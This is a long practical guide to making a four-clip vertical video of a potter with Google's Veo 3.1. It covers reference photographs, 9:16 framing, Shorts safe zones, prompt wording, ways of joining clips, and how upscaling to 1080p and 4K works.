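If the potter is a real person, photographs are better than generated views. An image model can change a face slightly when it draws a new view, and the video model will then copy the changed face. Chen and colleagues saw such changes in 2025 when they had the image models GPT-4o and DreamO show the same subjects in new settings. They didn't test Nano Banana, so the maker should compare the nose, hairline and jaw in the new view with the original before using it.

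### The potter's three images

The portrait should show the potter from the waist up, facing the camera, with her hands visible. The video will show her hands in close-up at the wheel, so any rings, short nails or scars should be easy to see. She should wear what she will have on under the apron in the video. A plain white T-shirt works well because it is easy to tell apart from the blue apron.

The apron should hang or lie flat against a white background, with the straps and pocket in view. Lighting matters most, because warm indoor bulbs can make blue cloth look grey or green. A simple apron is safer than one with ruffles or layers, since Li and colleagues found that MSR could merge the sleeves and skirts of elaborate dresses.

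The workshop photograph should show the wheel and the shelves behind it, from roughly the camera's height in the video. The potter should not be in it, because that would give the model a second, smaller and less clear picture of her face. Removing other blue cloths and any posters with faces also helps.

The prompt should then describe the three subjects in words that match the pictures. Google's example describes them as "a woman with short grey hair and a white T-shirt", "a blue canvas apron with one front pocket" and "a pottery workshop with wooden shelves". Reusing the files and descriptions for all four clips gives the model the same information each time.

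If the potter wears the apron throughout, a good alternative is to photograph her in it, or use Nano Banana to put it on her, and upload a front view, a side view and the workshop. The model then doesn't have to infer how the apron fits, and the side view shows her profile, but the apron appears in less detail. Gemini Omni accepts more images, so the maker can use all of them there.

### Common failures and what to change

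Google doesn't publish a guide to these faults. The remedies below are based on research into other models and on how Google builds its own examples, so they may not always work.

| What the clip shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The potter holds the pose from her portrait and barely moves | The model is copying the picture | Use a more neutral pose and describe her movements in the prompt |
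| A grey studio wall appears behind her | The portrait's background has carried over | Describe the workshop in more detail, or cut her out of the background |
| Her T-shirt turns blue, or the apron turns white | The model has blended the clothes | Describe each garment separately, or use a picture of her wearing both |
| A second woman stands in the workshop | There is a person in the workshop photograph | Remove the person from the photograph |
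| Her face changes when she turns to the shelves | No picture shows her profile | Add a side view, or keep her facing the camera |
| The apron's straps or pocket change shape | The picture hides them, or the design is too complex | Show the whole apron, or choose a simpler one |
| Her skin looks orange, or a hard shadow stays on her face | The portrait has tinted or harsh light | Take the portrait again in soft, neutral light |
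| The apron is missing | The prompt doesn't mention it | Say in the prompt that she is wearing it |

Every run starts from new noise, so one bad clip doesn't prove that a picture is at fault. If the same fault appears in two or three clips, the maker should replace one picture and leave the prompt unchanged, which makes it easier to tell whether the new picture helped. A good first test is a clip of the potter turning to her shelves and back, because it shows her face, her apron and the room from several angles.

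## Framing for a vertical screen

Once the reference images are ready, the user has to choose the video's aspect ratio. Generating a vertical video directly keeps more detail than cropping a wide one and lets the user compose the scene for a tall screen.

### What a crop throws away

At Veo's default resolution, a wide frame measures 1280 by 720 pixels. A 9:16 crop can keep the full height, but then it can only be 720 × 9/16 = 405 pixels wide. The share of the picture that survives is

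(405 × 720) / (1280 × 720) = 0.316, or about 32%.

A vertical video at the same resolution measures 720 by 1280 pixels, so the editing software has to enlarge the crop 1.78 times in each direction. It turns 291,600 pixels into 921,600, mostly by blending neighbouring ones, so the weave of the potter's apron and the grooves in the clay will look softer.

A native vertical frame has 3.16 times as many generated pixels as the crop. This supports Wong's promise of vertical video without "cropping or quality loss", at least compared with a crop. Google hasn't published a comparison of Veo's vertical and wide clips.

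The "faster results" that Fortin promised probably come from skipping the crop. Vertical and wide clips contain the same number of pixels, so they should take about the same time to generate.

Cropping also damages the composition. If the potter and an adult apprentice sit a third of the way in from each side of a wide frame, the centres of their faces are about 427 pixels apart. The crop is only 405 pixels wide, so the editor has to choose one of them or switch between them.

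Sideways movement is just as hard to keep in a vertical crop. If the potter takes eight seconds to walk across the wide frame, she spends only about two and a half seconds inside a fixed crop. An editor can slide the crop along with her, but this looks like a camera movement the maker may not have wanted.

An uncropped wide video fills only 32% of a 9:16 display. YouTube blurs the areas above and below horizontal video ads in Shorts, according to Google's *Your guide to YouTube Shorts ads*.

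Even with native vertical output, the model can put the top of the potter's head outside the frame, so the person making the video has to plan the shot. eWeek's *Google’s Veo 3.1 Can Turn Your Photos Into Viral-Ready Videos* (2026) overstates the feature when it says that native vertical output ensures the edges don't cut off characters or action.

### How one model makes several shapes

A single network can generate video in different shapes. *ContentV* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical design from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. An autoencoder shrinks each frame's height and width by a factor of eight. The software then groups the result into two-by-two patches, so each patch covers 16 by 16 pixels of the original frame.

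With this design, a 1280 by 720 frame becomes a grid 80 patches wide and 45 high, while a 720 by 1280 frame becomes one 45 wide and 80 high. Both grids have 3,600 patches, so they require the same amount of computation.

The network receives the patches as one long list, so it also needs each patch's position. *Movie Gen* (2024), a paper on a video model from Meta, describes adding to each patch learned numbers for its row, column and moment in time. Rows and columns have separate numbers, so the same network can handle a tall grid or a wide one.

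The software can set the frame's shape by starting from random noise of that shape. The model in *Decoupling Complexity from Scale in Latent Diffusion Model* (2025) infers the aspect ratio from the noise alone.

The network also has to learn what upright footage looks like, including where heads, hands and floors usually appear in a tall frame. In *Video Recognition in Portrait Mode*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2023) noted that existing research datasets consisted mainly of wide videos. They built an upright dataset with 400 categories and used it to study how the format affects recognition and where important content appears in the frame.

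Engineers often sort training videos into groups called buckets, because videos processed together normally need the same dimensions. Lin and colleagues used seven shapes, from 16:9 through square to 9:16, and put each clip in the nearest bucket. Meta used five shapes. Its first training set was 60% wide and 40% upright, but its high-resolution set was 80% wide and 20% upright. Meta's researchers preferred wide videos because they were longer, steadier and better-looking. A model trained on this mix has fewer upright examples to learn fine detail from.

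Some newer systems don't use buckets. *Lynx* (2025) describes packing videos of different shapes and lengths into one long sequence, with a mask that stops the network from mixing them. *Mage-Flow* (2026) applies a similar method to still images, and its model can make pictures from 512 by 2048 pixels to 2048 by 512.

Google reveals much less about Veo. Its *Veo 3 Tech Report* describes a transformer that removes the noise. ByteDance and Meta use the same type of network, so Veo probably works on a similar grid. But neither that report nor Google's *Veo 3 Model Card* (2025) mentions aspect ratios or the share of vertical footage in the training data.

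Veo 3 could already make vertical clips from text, so Google had almost certainly trained it on vertical footage. Google hasn't explained why vertical clips from reference images took until January. It may have had to train or test the model separately for vertical video with reference images.

### Setting the aspect ratio

In the Gemini API, developers have to set the aspect ratio to "9:16" to get vertical video, because the default is 16:9. App users should choose the vertical shape before generating the clip. Asking for a vertical video in the prompt doesn't replace this setting.

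Developers also have to put the setting in the right place. In *Veo 3.1 API aspect ratio parameter*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one developer complained that every clip came out wide despite a 9:16 setting. In the posted request, the settings are in the same block as the prompt, while Google's example has them in a separate block, so the service probably ignored the developer's settings and used the default.

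Other companies' versions of Veo 3.1 may have older limits. In March 2026, Adobe's tool still required 16:9 for clips with reference images. Hajar Toutsi, a community manager at Adobe, reproduced the error in a forum thread titled *not generate any video in 9 16 in veo 3 format*. Scenario, another company that offers Veo, listed the same restriction in April. Google had removed it in January, so these companies had probably not updated their tools. Anyone using Veo outside Google's products can check for the restriction by making one vertical test clip with reference images before preparing the rest.

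### When a picture has a different shape

A first frame has to fill the video frame, so an image with a different aspect ratio needs cropping, stretching or padding. Google Cloud's *Generate videos from an image* recommends images in 16:9 or 9:16, at 720p or higher, and warns that the service may resize other images or crop them around the centre.

NijatSafar (2026) reported in *VIO 3.1 auto-crops uploaded reference images to 9:16 without warning* that Adobe's tool cropped important parts out of a square picture without notice and made the video from what was left.

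The loss depends on the picture's shape:

| Shape of the picture | Share left after a 9:16 crop |
|---|---|
| 16:9, wide | 32% |
| 4:3, wide | 42% |
| 1:1, square | 56% |
| 3:4, upright | 75% |
| 9:16, upright | 100% |

Many phones take 3:4 photographs when held upright, so cropping even an upright photograph to 9:16 can remove a quarter of its area. Cropping a first frame before uploading it lets the maker choose what to lose. If the potter sits near the left edge of a wide photograph, an automatic crop around the centre could remove her completely.

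Another option is to have Nano Banana extend the picture upwards and downwards. The maker should then check that the potter's face hasn't changed.

A reference image doesn't have to match the video's shape, but upright references are safer. Models sometimes copy a reference image's composition, and a wide photograph of the workshop may not show the floor or the upper shelves. Veo would have to invent these to fill a tall frame, and could invent them differently in each of the four clips. An upright photograph from floor to top shelf leaves less for Veo to invent.

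Google doesn't explain how Veo resizes reference images, so each subject should be near the centre with some space around it. For the potter's portrait, the maker can add that space by extending the plain grey background. Black bars are a poor substitute because the model may treat them as part of the picture.

### Keeping clear of the buttons

The Shorts screen covers parts of the video. The like, dislike, comment and share buttons run down the right side, and the description sits at the bottom. A face that is well framed in the file can end up behind the text.

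No platform publishes a safe area for ordinary posts, according to *Social safe zones*, a help page from the video-editing company Tella. Google does publish a template for vertical ads, and AdKit's *YouTube Shorts Ad Safe Zones* lists the margins to keep clear on a 1080 by 1920 frame: 288 pixels at the top, 672 at the bottom, 48 on the left and 192 on the right.

Scaled to Veo's 720 by 1280 frame, these margins are 192 pixels at the top, 448 at the bottom, 32 on the left and 128 on the right. The remaining area is 560 by 640 pixels, or 39% of the frame. Its centre is 128 pixels above the middle of the frame and 48 pixels to the left, so a subject in the centre of the video is lower than ideal.

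The template is stricter than necessary for an ordinary Short because Google designed it for several ad formats, and ads can also have a large button near the bottom. The potter's face and hands should stay inside the area if possible. Her lap and the base of the wheel can go below it because it doesn't matter if the description covers them.

The maker can check a finished clip's framing in the Shorts editor by adding text or a sticker and moving it around. YouTube's *Enhance your Shorts* explains that this brings up visual guides. Icons show where the buttons may be, and white lines appear when something is too close to the edge. The maker can then delete the text or sticker.

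When a viewer scrolls through the content below a video in the main YouTube app, the player can crop a vertical ad to a square, according to Google's *Use square and vertical video to engage mobile customers*. A clip that will also run as an ad there therefore needs more careful framing at the top and bottom.

### Movements that suit a tall frame

Google's sample prompt for portrait video describes a Hawaiian waterfall, which is tall and moves downwards. Pottery also has useful vertical movements, such as pulling clay up into a vase, pouring water over the clay or reaching for a bowl on a high shelf.

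The camera can tilt from the potter's hands to her face or move slowly towards her. A top-down shot of the wheel also works, because the round wheel can fill the width of the frame. If she has to walk, she should come towards the camera, since she would quickly leave the narrow frame if she walked across it.

Two people fit more easily in a vertical frame if one stands behind the other, because side by side they have to be smaller. A vertical frame that covers the same width of the workshop as a wide frame has to show everything at 56% of the size, with more ceiling and floor filling the rest.

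### Recomposing one shot of the potter

A prompt for a wide clip might read: "Wide shot at eye level. The woman sits at her wheel on the left, shaping a bowl. She stands up and walks to the shelves on the right as the camera pans with her."

In a vertical frame, this prompt would probably make the potter tiny or push her out of view. The maker could change it to: "Medium shot at eye level, from directly in front of the wheel. The woman's face is in the upper part of the frame, with clear space above her hair. Her hands and the clay are in the middle. Shelves of pots rise behind her. She pulls the clay up into a tall vase as the camera moves slowly closer."

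The shelves are now behind the potter instead of beside her, so a narrow frame can show both. The rising clay replaces the walk as the main movement. If she has to fetch something in the story, the maker can use another clip that starts with her already at the shelves, reaching up.

In a 720 by 1280 frame, her face could be between 220 and 420 pixels from the top and her hands between 620 and 800. Both are inside the area that Google's ad template leaves free. Veo has no setting for exact positions and may follow the description only roughly. She appears larger as the camera moves closer, so without enough space above her hair at the start, her head could touch the top edge by the end.

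### Signs that the framing has failed

The maker should watch each clip to the end on a phone, since some of these faults appear only after the camera or the potter moves.

| What the clip shows | Likely cause | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| The whole video is wide | The aspect ratio setting is missing or in the wrong place | Set 9:16 and generate the clip again |
| The top of the potter's head is missing | The shot is too close, or the service cropped the first frame | Ask for space above her head, or crop the first frame by hand |
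| Black bars appear above and below the scene | The first frame contains bars, or the editor placed a wide clip in a vertical project | Remove the bars from the picture, or replace the wide clip |
| The potter looks unnaturally thin and the wheel is a tall oval in a top-down shot | An app has stretched a wide picture to fit | Crop the picture instead of stretching it |
| The potter is tiny, with a lot of ceiling and floor | The prompt describes a wide scene | Ask for a medium shot and put the background behind her |
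| Half of a person or object is outside the frame | The scene has too many things side by side | Remove one, or place it behind the other |
| The picture is correctly framed but soft | The clip may be an enlarged crop | Generate it in 9:16 |

Stretching is easy to recognise in a top-down shot. Stretching a whole 16:9 picture to fill a 9:16 frame makes a round wheel look 3.16 times as tall as it is wide.

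Black bars are sometimes a fault in the training data. *LTX-Video* (2025) describes cropping them out, and Lin and colleagues removed them too. Video makers can also add bars when editing, but YouTube's *Video resolution & aspect ratios* advises against this because the bars stop the player from fitting the video to the viewer's screen.

### When to generate wide and crop

Cropping is better when the creator needs the same performance in both the wide and vertical versions, because the crop uses the same footage. If the vertical version were generated separately, the potter would move differently and might shape a different bowl.

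Vertical framing matters most for advertisers, since Google recommends uploading horizontal, vertical and square versions of video ads. Google also suggests giving the versions different messages, and advertisers who do this can generate each one separately.

Anyone who plans to crop should ask for a still camera and keep the action in the middle third of the wide frame. Higher resolution also helps. A 9:16 crop from a 4K frame measures 1215 by 2160 pixels, more than a 1080 by 1920 video needs, although the upscaling model added some of that detail.

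Cropping also makes sense when a tool doesn't support vertical clips from reference images, or when the maker already has a wide clip that would be hard to repeat. The potter video is only for Shorts, and it has neither problem if the maker uses the Gemini API, so all four clips should be vertical from the start.

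## Writing the prompts and joining the clips

The reference images show what the potter, her apron and her workshop look like. The prompt has to describe the rest, including what she does, how the camera moves and what the viewer hears. Each clip lasts only eight seconds, so the maker also has to join clips without an obvious change in the potter, the room or the sound.

### The parts of a prompt

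Google's guide to Veo 3.1 tells users to include a subject, an action and a style. It treats the other parts as optional.

| Part | What it covers | Example for the potter |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Who or what the clip shows | A woman in her fifties with short grey hair |
| Action | What happens | She pulls the clay up into a tall vase |
| Style | The overall look | Realistic documentary style |
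| Camera | Position and movement | At eye level, moving slowly closer |
| Composition | How the shot is framed | Medium shot, with space above her hair |
| Lens and focus | What is sharp | The shelves behind her are out of focus |
| Light and colour | The mood of the scene | Soft morning light from a window on the left |

If the prompt doesn't mention the light, Veo may light the scene differently each time. This hardly matters for a single clip, but the potter's four clips have to match, so each prompt that describes the workshop should describe the light in the same words.

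Common film terms are the safest way to describe camera work. Google Cloud's *Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform video generation prompt guide* lists dozens of angles, movements and lenses, but warns that Google doesn't officially support some of the advanced ones. A medium shot at eye level is more likely to work than a "dolly zoom", in which the camera moves towards the subject while the lens zooms out.

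Google Cloud's *Best practices for generating videos* recommends one scene per short clip. In its example of a bad prompt, a detective finds a clue in a library, drives across the city and confronts a suspect in a warehouse. Google Cloud splits this into three clips. A single clip can still fit several small actions in one place. In another Google Cloud example, a character cuts open a book, takes out a data chip, hears a floorboard creak and hides the chip. The potter can slap clay onto the wheel and look up in one clip, but shaping a vase and taking the finished vase off a shelf need two.

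In the Gemini API, a Veo 3.1 prompt can contain up to 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, which is far more than you need to describe an eight-second video.

### Speech, sound effects and background noise

Veo 3.1 always generates sound in the API, so a prompt that doesn't mention sound leaves the soundtrack to the model. Users can ask for speech, sound effects such as a slap of clay, and background noise such as rain. Google Cloud recommends describing the sound and the picture in separate sentences.

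Google's guides give conflicting advice on how to write speech. The Gemini API guide tells users to put the words in quotation marks. Google Cloud advises against this because Veo may draw the quoted words on the screen, and recommends a colon instead, as in "A woman says: My name is Clara." Neither guide compares the two formats. The colon is the better first choice, since unwanted on-screen text would ruin the clip. If Veo changes the words or gives them to the wrong person, quotation marks are worth a try.

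The line also has to be short enough to say within the clip. People speak at about two and a half words per second, so an eight-second clip has room for 20 words at most, and fewer if the speaker does something first. In Google Cloud's example video about Clara, a historian, each of her lines is five to eight words long. The dialogue should be in English if possible, because Google hasn't evaluated Veo in other languages.

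The maker can describe the complete soundtrack to keep out other noises. One of Google Cloud's example prompts has two people talking in an interrogation room, where "the only other sounds are" a ticking clock and faint rain. Google Cloud also offers a negative prompt, a separate field for things that the video should leave out. Users should name these things, for example "wall, frame", without "no" or "don't". Google's table of settings for Veo in the Gemini API doesn't include this field, so developers using the API have to rely on the main prompt.

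### What extra detail adds

Google's guide compares short and detailed prompts for the same scene. In one pair, the short prompt has 37 words and asks for a desperate man in a green trench coat, a wall phone and a green neon light. The detailed version has 94 words and puts the phone on a brick wall, has the man dial it, moves the camera towards his tense jaw and blurs the background. Most of the added words describe something the viewer can see. The last few, about "urgency and isolation", give the model much less concrete guidance.

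The other pair of prompts is more relevant to how lively a clip looks. A 16-word prompt asks for a cute creature with snow leopard fur walking in a winter forest, and Google's caption describes the resulting animal as lethargic. A 74-word prompt produced a creature that runs faster. But the longer prompt also replaced "walking" with "happily prances" and asked for bouncy movements, so the verb may explain the difference better than the length does. For a livelier potter, a good first change would be from "works the clay" to "slaps the clay onto the wheel".

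### Whether short prompts now give livelier clips

Wong's claim that short prompts now give dynamic clips with richer dialogue rests on Google's own demonstrations. PetaPixel presented the January improvements as promises from Google. No Film School's *Google Announces That Its Veo Generative AI Model Has Gotten an Expressive* repeated the claim without testing it, and said keeping characters the same across scenes was still a problem. Google's release notes for developers don't mention livelier clips.

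Veo could invent dialogue before the January update, though the update may have made such dialogue better or more frequent. Replicate's *Get the most from Google Veo 3* reproduces a test from May 2025 in which a user called fofr asked Veo 3 for a stand-up comedian telling a joke but didn't supply the joke. Veo made one up, and fofr was surprised to find it funny.

Some of the liveliness may come from another model. Google Cloud's *Turn off Veo on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform's prompt rewriter* describes a tool that uses Gemini to add description, camera movements, speech and sound effects to a prompt, so a short prompt may be much longer by the time Veo uses it. Google Cloud's instructions for turning the tool off cover only Veo 2. Runware, which resells access to Veo, lists the rewriting as always active for Veo 3.1. Google hasn't explained whether it made short prompts work better by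 improving the rewriter, the video model or both.

It is now difficult to run a fair before-and-after test of the January update. Google's guide lists only one version of the standard Veo 3.1 preview, last updated in January 2026, so developers can't choose the October version. Someone who kept their prompts, pictures and clips from 2025 could run the same requests again, then ask viewers to compare the old and new clips without telling them which is which.

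### Four ways to join clips

The maker can reuse the reference images, start a clip from the last frame of the previous clip, specify both the first and last frames, or extend an existing clip. The table lists the limits for Veo 3.1 in the Gemini API.

| Method | What Veo works from | Length of the new footage | Highest resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same reference images | Up to three pictures and a prompt | 8 seconds | 4K |
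| Last frame of the previous clip | One frame and a prompt | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4K |
| First and last frames | Two frames and a prompt | 4, 6 or 8 seconds | 4K |
| Extension | The final second of a clip and an optional prompt | 7 seconds | 720p |

Clips in 1080p or 4K have to be eight seconds long.

### Reusing the reference images

With this method, every clip starts from the same original pictures. If the potter's nose is slightly wrong in the second clip, the mistake can't spread to the third. Her face may still vary between clips, but the fourth should match her portrait as closely as the first does.

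Only what is in the pictures and the prompt carries over from one clip to the next. The potter's position, the half-finished pot on her wheel and her voice start over in each clip, so the method works best when the viewer expects a change, such as a new camera angle or a jump forward in time.

Google Cloud recommends writing a detailed description of the character and their voice, then copying it unchanged into every prompt. In its example, the prompts describe Clara's eyes, hair, coat, scarf and accent in the same words in a Paris archive, on a bridge and in a courtyard, changing only the action and setting. Google Cloud used the same seed for these scenes and recommends this for keeping the voice consistent too, but it doesn't say how many attempts the video took.

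The repeated description probably helps more than the seed, which doesn't store a face or a voice. Runware also warns that automatic prompt rewriting affects reproducibility, presumably because Gemini can expand the same prompt in different ways.

### Starting from the last frame

The maker can save the last frame of one clip and use it as the first frame of the next. This carries over everything visible in the frame, including the light, the potter's position and any objects that have no reference image.

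A still frame has no sound and doesn't show which way things are moving. If the potter's hand is rising at the end of the first clip, it may stop or drop at the start of the second. Her voice may change as well.

Errors build up because each clip carries over the faults of the one before. Veo doesn't accept reference images alongside a first frame, so the maker can't add the original portrait to correct the potter's face. The fourth clip therefore starts from a face that Veo has already redrawn three times. The method works best for a single cut in the middle of an action.

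The chosen frame should be sharp and show the potter's face from the front. If the last frame is blurred, the maker can trim the clip back to a better one. Both clips will contain the chosen frame, so deleting one copy avoids a tiny pause at the join.

For these clips, Google Cloud advises users to describe only the movement, because the picture already shows the person, the setting and the light, and describing them again can interfere with the output. The prompt should call the potter "the woman" and leave out her hair and apron.

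### Fixing the first and last frames

When the user supplies the opening and closing images, Veo generates the movement between them. In Google's example, the first image shows a ghostly woman on a swing and the last shows the empty swing, so she fades away during the clip.

A four-clip video made entirely this way needs five pictures, because the closing image of each clip is also the opening image of the next. Errors can't build up from clip to clip, since every clip starts and ends on a picture the maker has checked. But the maker has to produce five pictures of the same woman in the same room, which moves much of the consistency problem to the image model.

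The middle of the clip is the weakest part. If the two pictures are too different, Veo may blend one into the other instead of showing a believable movement. ImagineArt, a company that sells access to video models, quotes another test by fofr, who used one picture for both ends and asked for a zoom into a woman's eye and back out. fofr reported that adding "no crossfade" to the prompt helped stop Veo from simply cutting back to the last frame.

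This method suits a shot that has to end on a particular image, or one that shows a change, such as a lump of clay becoming a vase. Gallegos and Iljic recommended it for transitions.

### Extending a clip

Extension continues the action from the final second (24 frames) of a clip. Veo can use those frames to continue the direction and speed of a movement, which a single frame doesn't show.

Each extension in the API adds seven seconds, up to 20 extensions and 148 seconds in total, so only clips of 141 seconds or less can be extended. Developers have to request eight seconds, so the new footage probably overlaps the existing clip, perhaps replacing its last second. Gangwar reported that Google Vids adds eight seconds, and Google hasn't explained the difference.

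The API sets several other conditions:

- Veo must have generated the clip, so developers can't extend phone footage.
- The clip must be in 720p, and the extended video stays at 720p.
- The clip must be in 16:9 or 9:16.
- Google deletes videos after two days, but extending a clip restarts the two-day period.
- Veo 3.1 Lite doesn't support extension.

Google also warns that Veo can't extend a voice effectively unless it is present in the final second of the clip. If the potter stops talking two seconds before the end, she may have a different voice when she speaks again. The maker can have her speak right up to the join, or keep her silent in the new footage.

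Errors build up here too. After the first extension, Veo works from a second of footage it generated in the previous step and no longer uses the potter's original face. Anything outside the frame during that second can also change. Gallegos and Iljic described extension as most useful for longer establishing shots, which show where a scene takes place. A slow camera move across the workshop would suit it because nobody's face has to stay the same.

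Three extensions give a 29-second video and four give a 36-second one, so a maker who wants 32 seconds would have to accept the shorter video or trim four seconds from the longer one.

### Joining clips with Gemini Omni

Omni supports all these methods, but developers need to make clear what each picture is for. Google's guide to Omni 1.1 uses the same form, two pictures and some text, for a request with first and last frames and for one with two reference images. The model relies on the text to distinguish them, so a developer who uploads the potter's portrait and her apron without explaining their purpose could get a video that begins on one and ends on the other.

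Setting the task to "reference_to_video" tells Omni to treat the pictures as references. Google recommends trying a clearer prompt first, because the setting adds some restrictions.

Omni is better for extending a shot of a person because it uses more of the earlier footage. Each extension with Omni 1.2 adds three to ten seconds, according to Releasebot. Veo is still the better choice for longer shots. Google lists 4 May 2027 as the earliest date it could retire Veo 3.1 from Google Cloud.

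### The potter's four prompts

In the story, the potter promises a tall vase, makes it and shows it off. The first three clips use the same three reference images. The description of the light in the prompts should match the workshop photograph, so a maker whose window is on the right should change it.

Clip 1:

> A medium shot at eye level, from directly in front of a potter's wheel, shows a woman in her fifties sitting at the wheel. She has short grey hair and wears a white T-shirt and a blue canvas apron with one front pocket. The pottery workshop has wooden shelves and soft morning light from a window on the left. Her face is in the upper part of the frame, with clear space above her hair. She slaps a ball of grey clay onto the wheel, then looks up at the camera. The camera is static, and the style is realistic documentary. In a low, warm voice with a Yorkshire accent, she says: This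 one is going to be tall. The only other sounds are the wet slap of the clay and the quiet hum of the wheel.

Clip 2:

> The shot is a close-up of a woman's hands at a potter's wheel, with the camera level with the clay. She wears a white T-shirt and a blue canvas apron with one front pocket. Behind her, out of focus, is a pottery workshop with wooden shelves, in soft morning light from a window on the left. Her wet hands pull the grey clay up into a tall, narrow vase with a flared rim. The camera is static, and the style is realistic documentary. The only sounds are the quiet hum of the wheel and wet clay sliding under her fingers.

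Clip 3:

> A medium shot at eye level shows a woman in her fifties with short grey hair, wearing a white T-shirt and a blue canvas apron with one front pocket. She stands in a pottery workshop with wooden shelves, in soft morning light from a window on the left. Her face is in the upper part of the frame, with clear space above her hair. She takes a tall, narrow white vase with a flared rim from the shelf beside her, turns to the camera and holds the vase still in front of her chest. The camera is static, and the style is realistic documentary. The only sounds are the soft scrape of the vase on the wood and birdsong outside.

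Clip 4, which starts from the last frame of clip 3:

> The camera moves slowly closer. The woman looks down at the vase, then up at the camera, and smiles. In a low, warm voice with a Yorkshire accent, she says: I said it would be tall. The only other sound is birdsong outside.

The first prompt is the longest, at 130 words, and uses less than a fifth of the API's limit. The second leaves out the potter's hair and age because mentioning them could lead Veo to show her face. The fourth describes her voice again because the frame has no sound.

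### Choosing a method for each cut

Reusing the reference images is enough for the cut between clips 1 and 2. The shot changes from medium to close-up, so the viewer doesn't expect her hands to be in exactly the same place. Her face is also out of view for eight seconds, which makes small differences in it harder to notice when it returns.

If the vase keeps collapsing or coming out the wrong shape in clip 2, the maker can set the clip's first and last frames, using an image of a lump of clay for the first and the finished vase for the last. She loses the reference images by doing this, but that matters less here because the clip doesn't show her face.

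The cut from clip 2 to clip 3 also uses the reference images. The vase needs days to dry and go through the kiln, so viewers should accept a change of colour and even slightly different light. But only the words "tall, narrow" and "flared rim" connect the two vases, so the maker should compare their shapes before going on.

Clip 4 continues the same moment as clip 3, so it should start from clip 3's last frame. The white vase has no reference image, so a new clip made from the original three pictures would probably show a different vase. Clip 3 ends with the potter facing the camera and holding still, which gives a sharp frame and avoids an awkward change of movement at the join.

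Extending clip 3 would also keep the vase, but it would limit the shot to 720p and make the video 31 seconds long. It wouldn't help with her voice either, because she doesn't speak in clip 3.

### Fixing the sound and light

The potter's voice is the detail most likely to change, because her reference images contain no sound. If clips 1 and 4 sound like different women, the maker should first check that both prompts describe her voice in the same words, then regenerate the less convincing clip. A simpler solution is to remove her line from clip 1 so that she speaks only once. The maker can also record both lines and add them in an editor, but the potter's lips may not match the recording.

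A sudden change in light is easiest to see between two shots of the same size. If clip 3 is much warmer than clip 1, the maker can try an editor's colour controls before paying for another attempt. The maker should correct clip 3 before saving its last frame, because clip 4 will copy the colour. Clips that start from the same frame can still stop matching if the light changes later, so the maker should compare their endings too.

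Veo may also add speech that nobody asked for, especially when a short prompt leaves room for the rewriter to add it. Describing the complete soundtrack makes this less likely. On Google Cloud, the maker can also put "speech, voice-over" in the negative prompt. Muting the clip works for the close-up of her hands, but in clip 3 her lips would still move.

Sometimes the API returns no video because a safety filter or another processing problem has blocked the audio. Google doesn't charge for these attempts. The maker can send the same request again, since Veo will probably generate different sound. If that fails too, it makes sense to shorten or reword the spoken line, and if the audio is still blocked, to remove the line and add the voice later.

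Google Cloud checks the text, pictures and videos that users submit against its safety filters. An error message that the prompt couldn't be submitted suggests that a filter blocked it, and the user then needs to change the wording or replace a picture.

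## Setting resolution and budget

Once the prompts are ready, the maker chooses a resolution, the number of pixels in each frame. Higher resolutions cost more with most models and take longer to generate. In the Gemini API, Veo 3.1 makes 720p video unless the developer asks for 1080p or 4K.

### What the numbers mean for an upright video

The number in 720p or 1080p is the pixel count of the frame's shorter side, which is the width of an upright video. 4K is named for the longer side, which has almost 4,000 pixels.

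| Resolution | Upright frame | Pixels per frame | Compared with 720p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480p | 480 × 854 | 0.41 million | 0.44 times |
| 720p | 720 × 1280 | 0.92 million | 1 |
| 1080p | 1080 × 1920 | 2.07 million | 2.25 times |
| 4K | 2160 × 3840 | 8.29 million | 9 times |

A 4K frame is three times as wide and three times as tall as a 720p frame, so software that enlarges a 720p clip to 4K has to turn each pixel into nine. In 2025, YouTube's own tool made 480p clips, which have less than half as many pixels as 720p clips.

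In the medium shot planned for the potter, her face would be about 133 pixels tall at 480p, 200 at 720p and 600 at 4K. A model that generates the 4K frame directly uses the prompt and her portrait to create all 600 rows of her face. An upscaler starts from the finished 200 rows and has to infer the detail between them.

### How upscalers fill in detail

The simplest way to enlarge a picture is to calculate each new pixel as a weighted average of its neighbours. This adds no detail, so the result looks soft.

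Modern upscalers use a neural network. Engineers take sharp videos, shrink them, and often add blur, noise and compression faults. They then train the network to reconstruct the originals from the damaged versions. The network learns, for example, that a certain faint pattern of grey usually comes from woven cloth.

Many different sharp pictures shrink to the same small one, so the network can't determine which is correct. If engineers train it only to keep the average error per pixel low, it tends to blend the possibilities into a smooth picture. If they also train it to produce realistic pictures, it generates a sharp version of one possibility, which looks better but may be wrong.

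Video gives the upscaler more information than a single image does. As the potter moves, the weave of her apron falls on slightly different pixels in each frame, and the upscaler can line up neighbouring frames and combine them. With camera footage, this can recover real detail. A generated clip has no real apron behind it, so the upscaler can only add detail that looks plausible and stays consistent between frames.

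Skin is difficult to upscale because viewers know what it should look like. An upscaler can smooth away the lines around the potter's eyes, which makes her look waxy and younger, or cover her cheeks with pores that weren't in her portrait. These errors are worst on small faces, where the upscaler has little detail to work from.

Small text often turns into sharp shapes that aren't letters when upscaled. If the label on a glaze jar is eight pixels tall at 720p, the upscaler has too little detail to reconstruct each letter, and Veo may not have drawn real letters to begin with. The maker can avoid this by keeping labels out of the workshop photograph and adding any captions in an editor after upscaling.

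Flicker appears when the upscaler fills in the same spot differently from one frame to the next. It is most visible in hair, woven cloth and wet clay, and a single still won't show it. Upscaling also sharpens existing mistakes, so a badly formed finger becomes easier to see.

### Whether Veo makes 4K video directly

Google's descriptions conflict on whether Veo 3.1 generates 1080p and 4K video directly or upscales to those resolutions. Wong announced "state-of-the-art upscaling to 1080p and 4K resolution" in January. But according to Google's developer guide, Veo 3.1 can "directly generate" 720p, 1080p or 4K video.

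Press reports also disagreed about Veo's native resolution. Ars Technica's *Google's updated Veo model can make vertical videos from reference images* reported on 13 January 2026 that Veo creates everything at 720p and that neither 1080p nor 4K is native. PetaPixel wrote that Veo's output stops at 1080p and is upscaled to 4K. Ars Technica spoke to a Google representative but cites that person only on which products offer upscaling, so its 720p claim may be its own reading of the announcement.

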